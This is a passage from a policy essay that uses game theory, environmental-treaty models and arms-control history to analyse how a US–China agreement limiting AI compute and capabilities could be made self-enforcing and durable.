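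The two views also differ on how insecurity affects leaders. A leader who is likely to lose office has less future to protect, but more to fear from a failed policy, than one who cannot be removed. *Peace through Insecurity*, by Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans, examined all national leaders from 1919 to 1992 and found that those at greater risk of losing office were less likely to start an international crisis. This is evidence against the idea that insecure leaders generally gamble abroad, though a secret AI programme might look less risky to them than a public confrontation.

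Autocrats can also be punished without elections. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, partly because of his conduct in foreign affairs. Xi's colleagues could in principle do the same, but he has spent years promoting allies and removing rivals.

Who replaces a leader may matter more. Research on bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001 found that non-democracies were more likely to end an alliance early when a new leader with a different base of support took over, but democracies were not. Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, found a similar pattern in alliances, votes at the United Nations and economic sanctions. In trade, a new leader with different supporters made change more likely in both democracies and non-democracies.

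Chinese restraint might therefore be steady under Xi but uncertain after him. He has no designated successor, so Washington cannot easily judge how long his promises would last. An AI agreement might also resemble a trade agreement more than an alliance, because it would affect the profits of large companies that support particular politicians. In that case, American democracy would offer less protection against a change of policy.

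Pairing two different political systems creates a separate difficulty. Leeds (1999), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation*, argued that governments differ in how credibly they can commit, how well they can bear the costs of a failed policy and how easily they can adjust when conditions change. Using a database of events between states, Leeds found that two democracies or two autocracies cooperated more readily than a democracy and an autocracy. The United States and China are a mixed pair, but so were the United States and the Soviet Union, and they managed to limit their missiles.

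### Hawks, doves and the Senate

A president's reputation affects whether an agreement wins domestic approval. According to the saying, only Nixon could go to China, because nobody could accuse a lifelong anti-communist of being soft. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) agree in *The Ratification Premium* that dovish presidents have a credibility problem when they propose arms reductions, since they might favour even a bad agreement. But doves can overcome this problem by winning the endorsement of well-informed legislators.

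Winning votes for a treaty can be expensive. Barack Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex while seeking votes for New START, his 2010 missile treaty with Russia. A president who needed votes for an AI treaty might have to offer more money for military AI, which could increase the competition the treaty was meant to slow.

*Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019) reports that Obama delayed the New START vote until after the midterm elections, when a few moderate Republicans felt freer to support him. The Senate approved the treaty 71 to 26, only four votes above two thirds of the full chamber. The article argues that opposition to New START was not unusual and that ideology does not fully explain it, so a less polarised Senate might still resist an AI treaty.

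As a hawk, Trump might find it easier than a Democrat to persuade Republicans to accept limits. But he would also have to want an agreement, and he had shown little enthusiasm for new guardrails before the September summit.

### The Iran deal

In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, China and four other powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. It would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. The Obama administration did not submit the deal to the Senate as a treaty. That March, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such an agreement with the stroke of a pen.

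Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but he objected that some of them would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles. He thought restraint on these terms was worth less than Obama had. In the prisoner's dilemma, that is a change in payoffs rather than in patience, and a player who does not want an agreement will leave it however patient he is.

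Iran stayed within the nuclear deal's main limits for about a year after the United States left, then passed both the stockpile and enrichment limits in July 2019. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. When Joe Biden tried to revive the deal, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave again, and his administration replied that it could not give one.

China was a party to the deal, so it has good reason to ask whether the United States would still honor an AI agreement after January 2029. *Re-election and Renegotiation*, by Buisseret and Bernhardt, shows that this uncertainty need not prevent a bargain. In their model, a deal made before an election becomes the starting point for any later renegotiation, so the threat of a new government can either help or wreck the talks. Beijing might offer better terms now to get an agreement in place if it expected a more hostile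 president in 2029, or wait if it expected a friendlier one.

### Treaty, statute and executive promise

The United States could accept limits on AI in three main legal forms.

| Form | Who must agree to it | Who can end it | What has happened to such commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two thirds of senators voting | In practice, the president | The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years, until Bush withdrew |
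| Statute | Both houses of Congress and usually the president | Congress, usually with the president | Trump declined to enforce the 2024 TikTok law for months |
| Executive promise | The president | Any later president | Trump left the Iran deal and cancelled Biden's 2023 order on AI |

A promise made by the executive alone is the quickest kind to make, but also the easiest to break. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The agreements he and Xi reached in 2026 have the same weakness, because neither Congress nor the Senate has approved them.

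Although a treaty is much harder to make, a president can leave it almost as easily. George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty without asking Congress. The Senate vote creates little legal protection, but it may still help a treaty last because it shows that both parties support the limits, and a later president may not want to repudiate something their own party supported.

A statute gives the best formal protection, because a new president cannot repeal it alone. It could also impose a compute cap directly on American companies and set penalties for breaking it. But the president controls enforcement. In April 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Supreme Court upheld the law, and Trump then repeatedly ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it.

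Congress can reinforce a treaty with a statute. In December 2023 it passed a law forbidding the president to leave NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress. A similar law could protect an AI treaty, although no court has decided whether such a restriction is constitutional.

Leaders may even want an agreement because it restricts their successors. Harstad and Kessler, in *Present Bias in Politics and Self-Committing Treaties*, study governments that want later governments to protect the environment but are tempted to consume more while in office themselves. A treaty lets them bind those later governments, and their model predicts that more countries will sign one for this reason when politics is unstable and polarised. The effect is strongest when each country's policy matters little to others, so it would probably be weaker for AI, where Washington and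 Beijing worry mainly about each other.

China's legal commitments offer less reassurance, because the Communist Party controls both the legislature that ratifies treaties and the courts that could enforce them. In 1984 China signed a treaty with Britain promising that Hong Kong's way of life would remain unchanged for 50 years after its return in 1997. In June 2017 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the treaty a historical document that no longer had any practical significance. For a Chinese promise to outlast Xi, an American president would have to give Xi's successors a reason to keep it.

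## What do models of environmental treaties teach about self-enforcing limits?

Governments can withdraw from environmental treaties, much as the United States did from the Iran deal. Economists have therefore spent decades working out which of these treaties give every member a reason to stay.

### When a coalition is stable

A coalition is stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) studied treaties that pass a test like this and found that they achieve little when many countries share a resource. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) gives a worked example from Barrett's early research.

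In a simple model, ten identical countries each choose how much pollution to cut. Each unit cut by any country is worth 10 to every country, and cutting *q* units costs a country *q*²/8. A country acting alone cuts 40 units, because cutting another would cost it more than the 10 it would gain. Treaty members also count the benefit to one another, so each of *m* members cuts 40*m* units.

| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | Payoff to a member that leaves |
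|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 3,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 4,600 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 6,200 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 32,600 |

In the model, no treaty with more than three members is stable. For example, a country that leaves a ten-member treaty saves 19,800 by cutting less and loses only 7,200, half from its own smaller cuts and half because the other nine each cut 40 units less. The nine could threaten to stop cutting altogether if a country left, but they would then do better to keep most of their cuts. A three-member treaty achieves about 12% of what full cooperation would. In another version of the model, many countries may sign, but only if full cooperation would barely improve on no treaty.

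Real environmental treaties have 25 members on average, according to Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*. This may be because governments think further ahead than the test assumes. A member of a five-country treaty may stay because it expects that its exit would lead a second country to leave too. Harstad's *On International Cooperation* (2024) reports that with this kind of foresight, treaties of 5, 8, 13 and 20 countries can also be stable.

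### Only two countries

With two countries, the same formulas give each 600 without a treaty and 800 with one. If either leaves, the other has nobody left to cooperate with and both return to 600, so both sign and stay.

This is encouraging for the United States and China, but the test assumes that everyone sees a departure and responds at once. A country could instead stay in the treaty and secretly cut only 40 units while its partner cut 80. Its payoff would be 1,000 and its partner's 400. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma with a critical discount factor, δ*, of 0.5. Harstad therefore thinks that getting countries to comply can be harder than getting them to join.

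Less patient governments can still sign a weaker treaty. If δ is only 0.3, the two countries can sustain cuts of 64 units each instead of 80 and get 84% of the gain from full cooperation. The last few units of cuts add little to the joint benefit but a lot to the temptation to cheat. A compute cap somewhat looser than the ideal might work the same way if the danger from AI rises gradually. But if AI becomes uncontrollable beyond some point, a cap set just above that point would give no protection.

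### Punishments that both sides would rather cancel

Under grim trigger, a breach leads to a permanent race. Both governments would gain by stopping together, since with the usual payoffs each would get 3 a round instead of 1. If they can talk, they will be tempted to forgive the breach, and a government that expects forgiveness has little reason not to cheat. An agreement is renegotiation-proof if the players would never all prefer to skip the punishment and go back to cooperating.

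Shared danger makes this problem worse. If any racing lowers both states' payoffs by 1 a round, δ* under grim trigger falls to 0.25, as calculated earlier, so restraint looks easier to sustain. But mutual racing then gives each state 0, so each would gain 3 a round by forgiving, up from 2. That larger gain makes the threat to race forever harder to believe.

One remedy is a penance in which the cheat stays restrained for a while as the victim races alone. If the penance lasted two rounds, the victim would have no reason to forgive early, because it would get 5 in each round instead of 3. The cheat would accept the penance because refusing would start the two rounds again. With the usual payoffs, this works if δ is at least 0.58, slightly more than grim trigger needs. If both sides lose 1 a round from racing, one round of penance is enough and δ needs to be only 0.25, the same as for grim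 trigger.

But the side that cheated has to be willing to fall behind for a while. If restraining itself while the other side races is worth −10 instead of 0, and racing does no shared harm, even one round of penance requires a δ of about 0.85. A milder penalty, such as a lower compute cap for a year or the loss of a deposit, would be easier to accept.

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) used a similar requirement to explain why the number of countries matters. It found that three countries are too many to sustain full cooperation on some problems, but 200 can sustain it on others. For example, suppose each country that keeps a limit loses 5 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 2. Three countries gain 1 each by cooperating. If one cheats, the other two can suspend their own limits until the cheater has kept its limit for a round. They get 2 each in that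 round, so they prefer punishing to forgiving. With four countries, cooperation is worth 3 each but punishing still gives only 2, so the other three would rather forgive. If the benefit were 0.025 instead of 2, about 200 countries could cooperate, but each would gain almost nothing.

Two countries in a prisoner's dilemma do not have this difficulty. The victim of cheating always gains more from racing alone than from mutual restraint, so it will want to carry out the penance.

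### Technology that changes the temptation to cheat

A country with plenty of wind and solar power gains less by breaking a limit on emissions. *Compliance Technology and Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Harstad, Lancia and Russo, 2019) models this as a repeated game in which countries invest in technology each round before deciding how much to pollute. Very patient governments can choose the most efficient technology. Less patient ones may have to invest inefficiently so that they can trust each other later.

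Countries in a self-enforcing climate agreement should build more renewable energy and less drilling equipment than they would otherwise want. They should also spend less on adapting to a warmer climate, because a country protected from the damage has less to lose if the agreement collapses. The countries least interested in cooperating have to distort their investments most, since they are the most tempted to cheat.

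For AI, spare chips and data centres resemble drilling equipment, while tools that get more out of existing models resemble renewable energy. If each state spent 0.2 a round on such tools, and having them reduced the value of a breach by a further 1, mutual restraint would be worth 2.8 and a breach 3.8. δ* would fall from 0.5 to 0.36, so the spending could be worthwhile even if the tools were otherwise a poor investment.

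Defences are harder to classify because their effect depends on what they protect against. Protection against AI accidents would make a race less frightening, so it might weaken an agreement, as adaptation does in the climate model. But protection against a rival's AI should strengthen an agreement, because it would reduce what the rival could gain by cheating.

Too much clean technology can also make an agreement harder to enforce. In *Prices vs. Quantities for Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Harstad, Lancia and Russo (2021) modelled countries that could choose any level of emissions. They found that when clean technology is cheap, an agreement may have to limit investment in it. Countries with abundant renewable energy would hardly increase their emissions after another country's breach, so other countries would not fear their retaliation. Similarly, if the United States or China dismantled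 its largest data centres, it would be less tempted to race but also less able to respond to a breach by the other.

The same paper compares fixed investment targets with taxes and subsidies, which leave decisions to companies. Companies that see an agreement breaking down change their plans immediately, which makes the punishment harsher. They may also react to a false alarm. AI laboratories that heard rumours of a breach could start racing before either government knew what had happened.

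### How long the limits should last

Governments that expect new negotiations soon have a reason not to invest in clean energy, because a country that can cut emissions cheaply will probably have to accept a tighter limit. Economists call this a hold-up problem. It usually makes short treaties worse, but Battaglini and Harstad showed in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (2016) that it can also help attract members.

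In their model, if a country that was expected to join stays out, the others may sign a short treaty while they wait for it to return. The short treaty discourages investment, which also hurts the absent country, so it has more reason to join at once. A coalition with enough members signs a long treaty, which avoids discouraging investment. Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) found that this effect disappears if countries can quickly install clean technology that is cheap enough, because short treaties then do little harm.

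The United States and China cannot use this threat against each other, since one country cannot sign a treaty by itself. The hold-up problem could still affect them. A government that expected to renegotiate a compute cap in a year might build extra data centres to improve its bargaining position, or avoid reducing its dependence on large training runs.

A long agreement would reduce that incentive but might lock in limits that soon became obsolete. Harstad (2024) discusses a compromise in which the old limits stay in force until the parties agree on new ones. For AI, this would also avoid a fixed expiry date from which cooperation could unravel.

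### When nobody knows where the danger begins

A catastrophe with a known threshold can enforce cooperation without any threat of retaliation. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and ten more costing €1 each. Every contributed chip paid each group member €0.05. In the basic version, each member lost €15 if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips.

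If the other nine students contributed 15 chips each, the tenth could either spend €6 on the last 15 chips or lose €15. Contributing was clearly better, so the students only had to coordinate. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range reduced the chance of the loss by one percentage point. Each of these chips was worth €0.20 to the student who bought it, including the €0.05 payment, and €2 to the whole group. The group would have done best to contribute 200 chips, but no student gained by spending €1 on a chip.

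| What the students knew | Groups that avoided the loss | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150, loss of €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 chips |
| Threshold of 150, loss of €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 chips |
| Threshold of 100 to 200, loss of €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 chips |
| Threshold of 100 to 200, loss of €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 chips |

The students could make non-binding pledges before contributing. When they knew the threshold, 98% contributed at least what they had pledged, and both failures came from one person giving far less. When the threshold was uncertain, most students broke their pledges.

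Reducing uncertainty about the threshold helped only when very little remained. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted a dividing line between success and failure. Four of ten groups succeeded when the threshold was between 145 and 155, which made an expensive chip worth €1.55 to its buyer. When the range widened to between 140 and 160, the chip's value fell to €0.80 and none succeeded.

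These games had a single round of contributions. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, gave groups of six people ten rounds to reach a threshold. When they knew it was $120, 90% of groups contributed enough. When it could be anywhere from $0 to $240, only 30% reached $120. When a warning halfway through the game narrowed the range to between $108 and $132, 70% reached $120, although with ten groups in each condition the improvement was not statistically significant. With a vaguer warning, only 40% did.

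Governments deciding whether to limit AI face the uncertain version of this game, because nobody knows how capable a system must be before people lose control of it. They also do not know the odds that the threshold lies at any given level, and *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found this kind of uncertainty particularly damaging to cooperation. But uncertainty may do less harm between two countries, because each receives half the joint benefit of its own caution, while each student in the game received a tenth.

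Negotiators could choose a clear line themselves, such as a compute cap. That would make breaches easier to identify, but crossing the line would not by itself cause a catastrophe, so the parties would still need to punish whoever crossed it.

### Why Montreal worked better than Kyoto

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited and later phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member of the United Nations has joined it. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs between members and outsiders, so staying out became more costly as more countries joined. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that this turned participation into a coordination game, in which each country wanted to join if the others did.

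The payoffs were also unusually favourable. Chemical companies could develop substitutes at a tolerable cost, and the US government expected large health benefits for Americans even if other countries did nothing. Poorer countries received money to help them switch. The Montreal Protocol's success therefore does not show that trade restrictions could have kept countries in a treaty that its main members found expensive.

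The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required deeper changes, because fossil fuels powered most of the world economy and had no cheap substitute. According to Harstad, only 37 countries had binding limits on greenhouse gases. The United States never ratified the treaty, and China had no limit under it. A country that exceeded its limit was supposed to make up 1.3 times the excess in the next period, but it could avoid this penalty by leaving the treaty. Canada, which was far from meeting its target, withdrew in 2011.

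Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that tightening Kyoto's limits would not help unless a new treaty also enforced participation and compliance. Strong trade restrictions might enforce both, but countries might not believe that others would impose them. Barrett preferred separate, linked agreements on individual gases.

Washington and Beijing could copy the Montreal Protocol by denying advanced chips to countries that refused to join an AI agreement. They would find it harder to use chips against each other, because the United States already withholds its best chips from China and so cannot threaten to start. It could relax its export controls as part of a deal and restore them after a breach, but China would keep the chips it had already bought.

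Existing AI models could substitute for more advanced ones, as other chemicals did for CFCs under the Montreal Protocol, if a government mainly wants AI to be widely used, but not if it wants to reach AGI first.

### When a breach can cripple the punisher

A country that exceeds its emissions limit for a year adds a little to the greenhouse gases that have built up over more than a century. The other countries can respond the next year as strongly as before, and burning more coal does not help the violator stop them. By contrast, a breach of an AI agreement could be sudden and leave the victim unable to respond.

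This matters most for the milder punishments that make an agreement renegotiation-proof. With the usual payoffs and a δ of 0.9, one round of penance easily deters an ordinary breach. But if the victim may never be able to respond, leaving the cheat with 5 in every later round, one round deters only when the chance of this is below about 3%. Ten rounds would raise the limit to about 44%, roughly the same as under grim trigger.

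During ten rounds of penance, the victim would race alone for all ten. This would mean years of extra pollution in a climate treaty, but in AI it could give the victim a decisive advantage of its own. A cheat that expected this would refuse to stop racing. The penalty would have to hurt the cheat without letting the victim race, for example by making the cheat give up chips.

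## Can small stages keep the temptation to cheat low?

If negotiators cannot find a punishment that is both harsh and safe, they can try to reduce what each side can gain from a single breach. Schelling (1980) illustrates this in *The Strategy of Conflict* with two people who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second is tempted to keep the money, and because both know this, neither pays. Splitting the gift into many small payments makes the single bargain work like a repeated game, in which each can test the other and never risks more than one payment.

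### How large can a step be?

Suppose a government gains an extra *k* for every unit of its concession that it holds back while the other side delivers. Each unit that both sides deliver is worth *v* to it. If a share *s* of what remains is due now, cheating gains *ks* and loses the rest of the bargain, worth δ*v*(1 − *s*). The government complies if

*s* ≤ δ*v*/(*k* + δ*v*).

If *k* is 2, *v* is 1 and δ is 0.9, each step can cover up to 31% of what remains. At that maximum, the first three steps would cover 31%, 21% and 15% of the whole bargain, and about 16% would be left after five.

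This rule is too generous, because it treats everything that remains as arriving in the next round. In fact it arrives in steps, and the later ones are worth less today. If every step takes the same share of what remains, the condition becomes

*s* ≤ 1 − *k*/[δ(*k* + *v*)],

which lowers the limit from 31% to 26%. The correction matters more for less patient governments.

| δ | Largest step, simple rule | Largest step, corrected rule | Steps needed to complete 90% |
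|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 23% | none | – |
| 0.70 | 26% | 5% | 48 |
| 0.80 | 29% | 17% | 13 |
| 0.90 | 31% | 26% | 8 |
| 0.99 | 33% | 33% | 6 |

Small stages cannot replace patience. If δ is below two thirds, no step is small enough to deter cheating, because dividing the bargain into smaller steps also spreads the later steps over more rounds.

Faster steps can keep the temptation to cheat low, to some extent. If δ is 0.9 over a year, eight yearly steps complete 90% of the bargain in eight years. With quarterly steps, δ between steps is about 0.97, and seven steps reach 90% in 21 months. With monthly steps, it takes six months. Each side has to confirm one step before taking the next, so the schedule can move only as fast as the inspections.

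### The last step

The last step has no later steps to protect it, so the schedule unravels like any agreement with a known last round.

*Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) studies two players who can increase their cooperation but never reduce it. Disarmament is one of its examples, since complex weapons are hard to rebuild. Irreversibility stops a player from taking back past concessions, but it also weakens punishment, because the victim of a breach can only refuse to concede more. Cooperation therefore has to keep rising forever without reaching its limit. When every unit of concession has the same cost and benefit, the paper's solution matches the corrected rule above, with each step 26% smaller than the one before.

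Cooperation may stop well short of the ideal if each further concession hurts the player making it more than the last. In one of Lockwood and Thomas's examples, a player who concedes *c* loses *c*²/2 per round and gains whatever the other concedes. Both would do best at *c* = 1, but with a δ of 0.8 they never get past 0.8. At 0.9, for instance, a player who conceded slightly more would lose 0.9 per extra unit, while the matching concession in the next round would be worth only 0.8 per unit today.

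At 0.8, each player still gets 96% of the best possible payoff. But as with a loose compute cap, stopping short is a minor loss only if the danger falls steadily with each concession.

Lockwood and Thomas found that cooperation is easier when concessions can be partly reversed. A cheat is more tempted because it can take back some of what it conceded, but its victim can do the same, and this harsher punishment outweighs the added temptation. If concessions are at all reversible, sufficiently patient players can cooperate fully from the start. The two sides can also take turns instead of acting at the same time. This never produces a better result, though very patient players lose almost nothing by it.

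In *Irreversibility and Monitoring in Dynamic Games*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested some of this in a laboratory. When people could not take back contributions to a shared fund, they gave less in the early rounds, and any initial gap between two partners lasted longer. Poor monitoring reduced contributions throughout.

Conditional promises can also protect the last step. In *Joint Projects without Commitment*, Admati and Perry (1991) modelled partners who take turns paying towards a project and cannot recover what they have paid. They may leave a project unfinished even when it would be worth completing. If they make pledges that fall due only once the pledges cover the full cost, the result is efficient. In an AI agreement, each country could put chips under the other's seal and dismantle them only after both had sealed their full share. The chips would need to be stored where neither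 country could simply break the seals and use them.

### Starting small to learn about the rival

The rule for step size assumes that each government knows what the other wants. If a government doesn't know, small early stages can also show whether the other can be trusted. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson 1999) modelled partners who are unsure of each other and jointly decide how much to put at stake over time. Watson's later paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, found that trustworthy partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are at first, provided they generally start small and let the stakes grow.

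The stakes must not grow too fast. Hua and Watson (2022) point out in *Starting small in project choice* that an untrustworthy partner will otherwise wait to betray until the gain is larger. In each round of their model, cooperation gives the partner a payoff proportional to the stakes, while betrayal gives a larger payoff once and ends the relationship.

If cooperation yields 1 per unit at stake and δ is 0.9, endless cooperation at constant stakes is worth 10, so a partner who can get 12 by betraying will eventually do so. If it waits one round while the stakes grow by a factor *g*, it gets 1 + 10.8*g* instead of 12, so it will betray now only if the stakes are growing by less than about 2% a round. A partner who can get 20 will betray now if they are growing by less than about 6%. If they are growing by more than 11%, every untrustworthy partner prefers to wait.

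These models imply a different schedule from Lockwood and Thomas's. If the governments know each other's payoffs, the first step can be the largest, because that is when they have the most future cooperation to lose. If they are mainly worried about each other's intentions, the first step should be small. Washington and Beijing face both the temptation to cheat and doubts about each other's intentions, so they might begin with less than the calculated maximum of 26%.

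A first step can also be too small to show whether the other side plans to cheat later. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) had people at the University of Wisconsin play two prisoner's dilemmas in a row with the same partner. Pairs earned most when about a third of the total stakes came in the first game. In theory, if the first game is worth much less than that, even people who plan to cheat in the second lose little by cooperating in the first, so their cooperation is weak evidence of what they will do next. Players who could choose the split moved towards the best one, and gained more from it than players who were assigned it.

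Partners who start small also give up the benefits of full cooperation in the meantime. *Building trust* (Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, 2021) found in theory and in experiments that people sometimes earn less with gradual trust than when they must trust completely or not at all.

### What happened in staged arms agreements

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It gave them three years and divided the destruction of the longer-range missiles into two phases, the first lasting up to 29 months (Reagan Library, 1987). The treaty took effect on 1 June 1988, and both sides finished by 1 June 1991, according to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*. They destroyed 2,692 missiles (*Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*).

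START I, signed in July 1991, cut long-range weapons in three phases over seven years. It took effect only in December 1994 because the collapse of the Soviet Union left nuclear weapons in four countries. NTI's *START I Treaty* gives an interim limit of 2,100 missiles and bombers after three years and a final limit of 1,600. The copy of the treaty published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) limits warheads to 9,150 after three years, 7,950 after five and 6,000 after seven. The preamble to New START, which replaced START I, confirms that the parties achieved these reductions.

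The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, started with a very small step. Members had to destroy 1% of their most dangerous weapons within three years, 20% within five, 45% within seven and all of them within ten. They could get the final deadline extended to April 2012.

| Agreement | Planned schedule | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Everything within three years | Both sides finished on time |
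| START I | Three phases over seven years | It started three years after signature, and both sides then met the limits |
| START II | Two phases | It never took effect |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1%, 20%, 45% and 100% within three, five, seven and ten years | Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023 |

The United States and Russia missed their deadlines for destroying chemical weapons mainly because the work was expensive and technically difficult, and because people living near American storage sites objected to incineration. Neither country responded to the other's delays by halting its own destruction work. Inspectors could see that the work was continuing, which made a delay look different from a breach. An AI agreement would need a similar way to tell delays from breaches, since a government that wanted to cheat could also claim technical problems.

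These successes are weak evidence for the theory of small steps. In START I, the largest cut came last. The United States began with about 10,600 warheads under the treaty's counting rules and had to cut roughly 1,400 in the first phase, 1,200 in the second and 1,950 in the third. It also did not wait for Russia to match each cut. By October 1996, less than two years after the treaty took effect, the United States had removed 54% of the warheads it had to give up and was ahead of Russia, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On*. Governments that feared cheating at every step would not have behaved this way. The Cold War was ending, and both countries had more weapons than they needed, so *k* was probably low.

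The INF Treaty also shows why governments may comply with the last step of an agreement. The two sides still had thousands of long-range warheads and were negotiating START I, so a government that hid its last few missiles would have put more than the INF Treaty at risk. That protection did not last, however. Inspections ended in 2001, and in 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. The treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019 after the United States withdrew (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 2019).

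START II was supposed to be the next stage, with cuts to between 3,800 and 4,250 warheads in its first phase. According to NTI, Russia abandoned it in June 2002, partly because the United States had left the ABM Treaty. A staged process can therefore fail because of a dispute over a different agreement.

Stages also cannot cover what a country never declares. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons, someone poisoned a former Russian spy with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it.

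### What could an AI agreement stage?

Reporting, compute caps and capability ceilings differ in how easily a state can reverse each one and how much it could gain from a single breach.

| Limit | Can a state reverse its own step? | Possible gain from one breach |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting chips and large training runs | It can stop reporting but cannot take back what it has disclosed | Secret computing capacity |
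| Cap on training compute | Quickly if it has kept the chips, slowly if it has scrapped them | A stronger model |
| Ceiling on capability | It can resume development but has lost time | AI that speeds up further AI research |

Reporting is a natural first stage because it requires little from either side and gives inspectors a baseline for later stages. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 could serve as practice. Schelling thought that small preparatory bargains let each side show that it understands the value of trust. He also warned against running out of minor issues. If only the biggest question remains, a side may look too eager just by proposing talks.

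Compute caps are the easiest limits to divide into small stages, because negotiators can lower them by any amount and inspectors can count chips. Schelling noted that parties may have to bargain over something observable even when it is not what they care about. Compute would be the observable proxy for dangerous capabilities.

Keeping unused chips in storage would make the cuts reversible, which strengthens punishment in Lockwood and Thomas's model. But a country that cheats could use its stored chips for a breakout, and the model doesn't include the possibility that the cheater gains a decisive advantage that stops the other country from responding.

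Punishments need to be divisible too. If the only response to a breach is to abandon the agreement, a country could exceed its cap by 2%, then by another 2%, and never provoke the other into acting. Schelling described this tactic and recommended small penalties for small transgressions. For example, a country could respond to a 2% breach by raising its own cap by the same amount until the other returned to its limit.

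A capability ceiling is harder to divide because the gain from a breach may have little to do with its size. Suppose that cheating at any step, however small, has a probability *q* of winning outright, and that victory is worth *W*. Even with an almost invisible step, restraint then requires

*qW* ≤ δ*v* × (the share of the bargain that remains).

If *W* is 10, *v* is 1 and δ is 0.9, *q* can be at most 9% at the start. After five steps under the simple rule, when 16% of the bargain remains, that limit falls to 1.4%. A threshold that could give one side a decisive lead is therefore most dangerous near the end of the schedule. Negotiators could set a ceiling well below the suspected threshold from the beginning, so that exceeding the ceiling once would not be enough to win. Nobody knows where the threshold is, so the margin would have to be wide.

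The order of concessions matters even if no single step is decisive. In a model of states that bargain over resources, Fearon found that when small transfers greatly change the military odds, a series of concessions can almost or completely eliminate the weaker state. China might accept several steps that each looked reasonable, such as revealing where its data centres are, and then find that it could no longer resist American demands. Each stage would need to include concessions by both countries and leave both able to respond to a breach.

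### Slow schedules and growing compute

The arms treaties allowed three to ten years to reduce stocks that were no longer growing, but at the current pace, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter would grow sixteenfold in three years. A long schedule would also be a problem in Gan's model, where the response window shrinks and the agreement lasts about 19 months. Eight yearly steps would take far too long and seven quarterly steps slightly too long, while monthly steps would fit easily if inspectors could work that fast.

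Growing compute may also increase the temptation at each step. If *k* rises by 20% a step, the simple rule leaves 25% of the bargain unfinished after five steps instead of 16%. The corrected rule gives a worse result, because with a δ of 0.9 and a *v* of 1, no step is small enough once *k* stays above 9, which happens by the tenth step. If both governments can foresee this, the schedule unravels from the beginning.

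Stopping the growth of compute should therefore come before most of the cuts. But a freeze would preserve the American lead in computing power, so China would probably demand a large concession in return. If the United States agreed to cut its compute substantially at the same time, the first step would no longer be small.

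## What else could lengthen the horizon?

Small stages, cheaper monitoring and laws that bind a leader's successors all make restraint easier to keep. Other measures work on different parts of the grim trigger condition, which compares the temptation with the cheat's later losses:

T − R ≤ (R − P) × δ/(1 − δ).

Governments can raise δ by responding faster to cheating, or increase the cheating side's losses. They can also make falling behind less dangerous and reduce the chance that a breach brings outright victory.

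### Frequent reviews and prepared responses

The lag before punishment includes the time to discover a breach and the time to respond. If reviews take place once a year and a response takes six months, a breach just after a review goes unpunished for 18 months. With a hazard rate of 0.5 a year, impatience of 5% a year and the usual payoffs, restraint holds only if the lag is 15 months or less. Quarterly reviews and a response ready within a month would cut the longest lag to four months and raise δ from 0.44 to 0.83.

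A government can prepare a response by suspending a penalty instead of abolishing it, as the United States and China do in the trade truce they reached in Busan, South Korea, in 2025. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) lists the measures China kept suspended in November 2026, including extra tariffs, port fees and export controls on 16 American entities. The United States kept its measures against Chinese shipping suspended. Either government can restore a penalty by letting the suspension lapse. Under an AI agreement, each could draft an order raising its own compute cap and leave only the date blank.

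Fast responses are dangerous if inspectors make mistakes. If each quarterly review had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the agreement would have only a 36% chance of going five years without one. The first response should therefore be small and easy to reverse.

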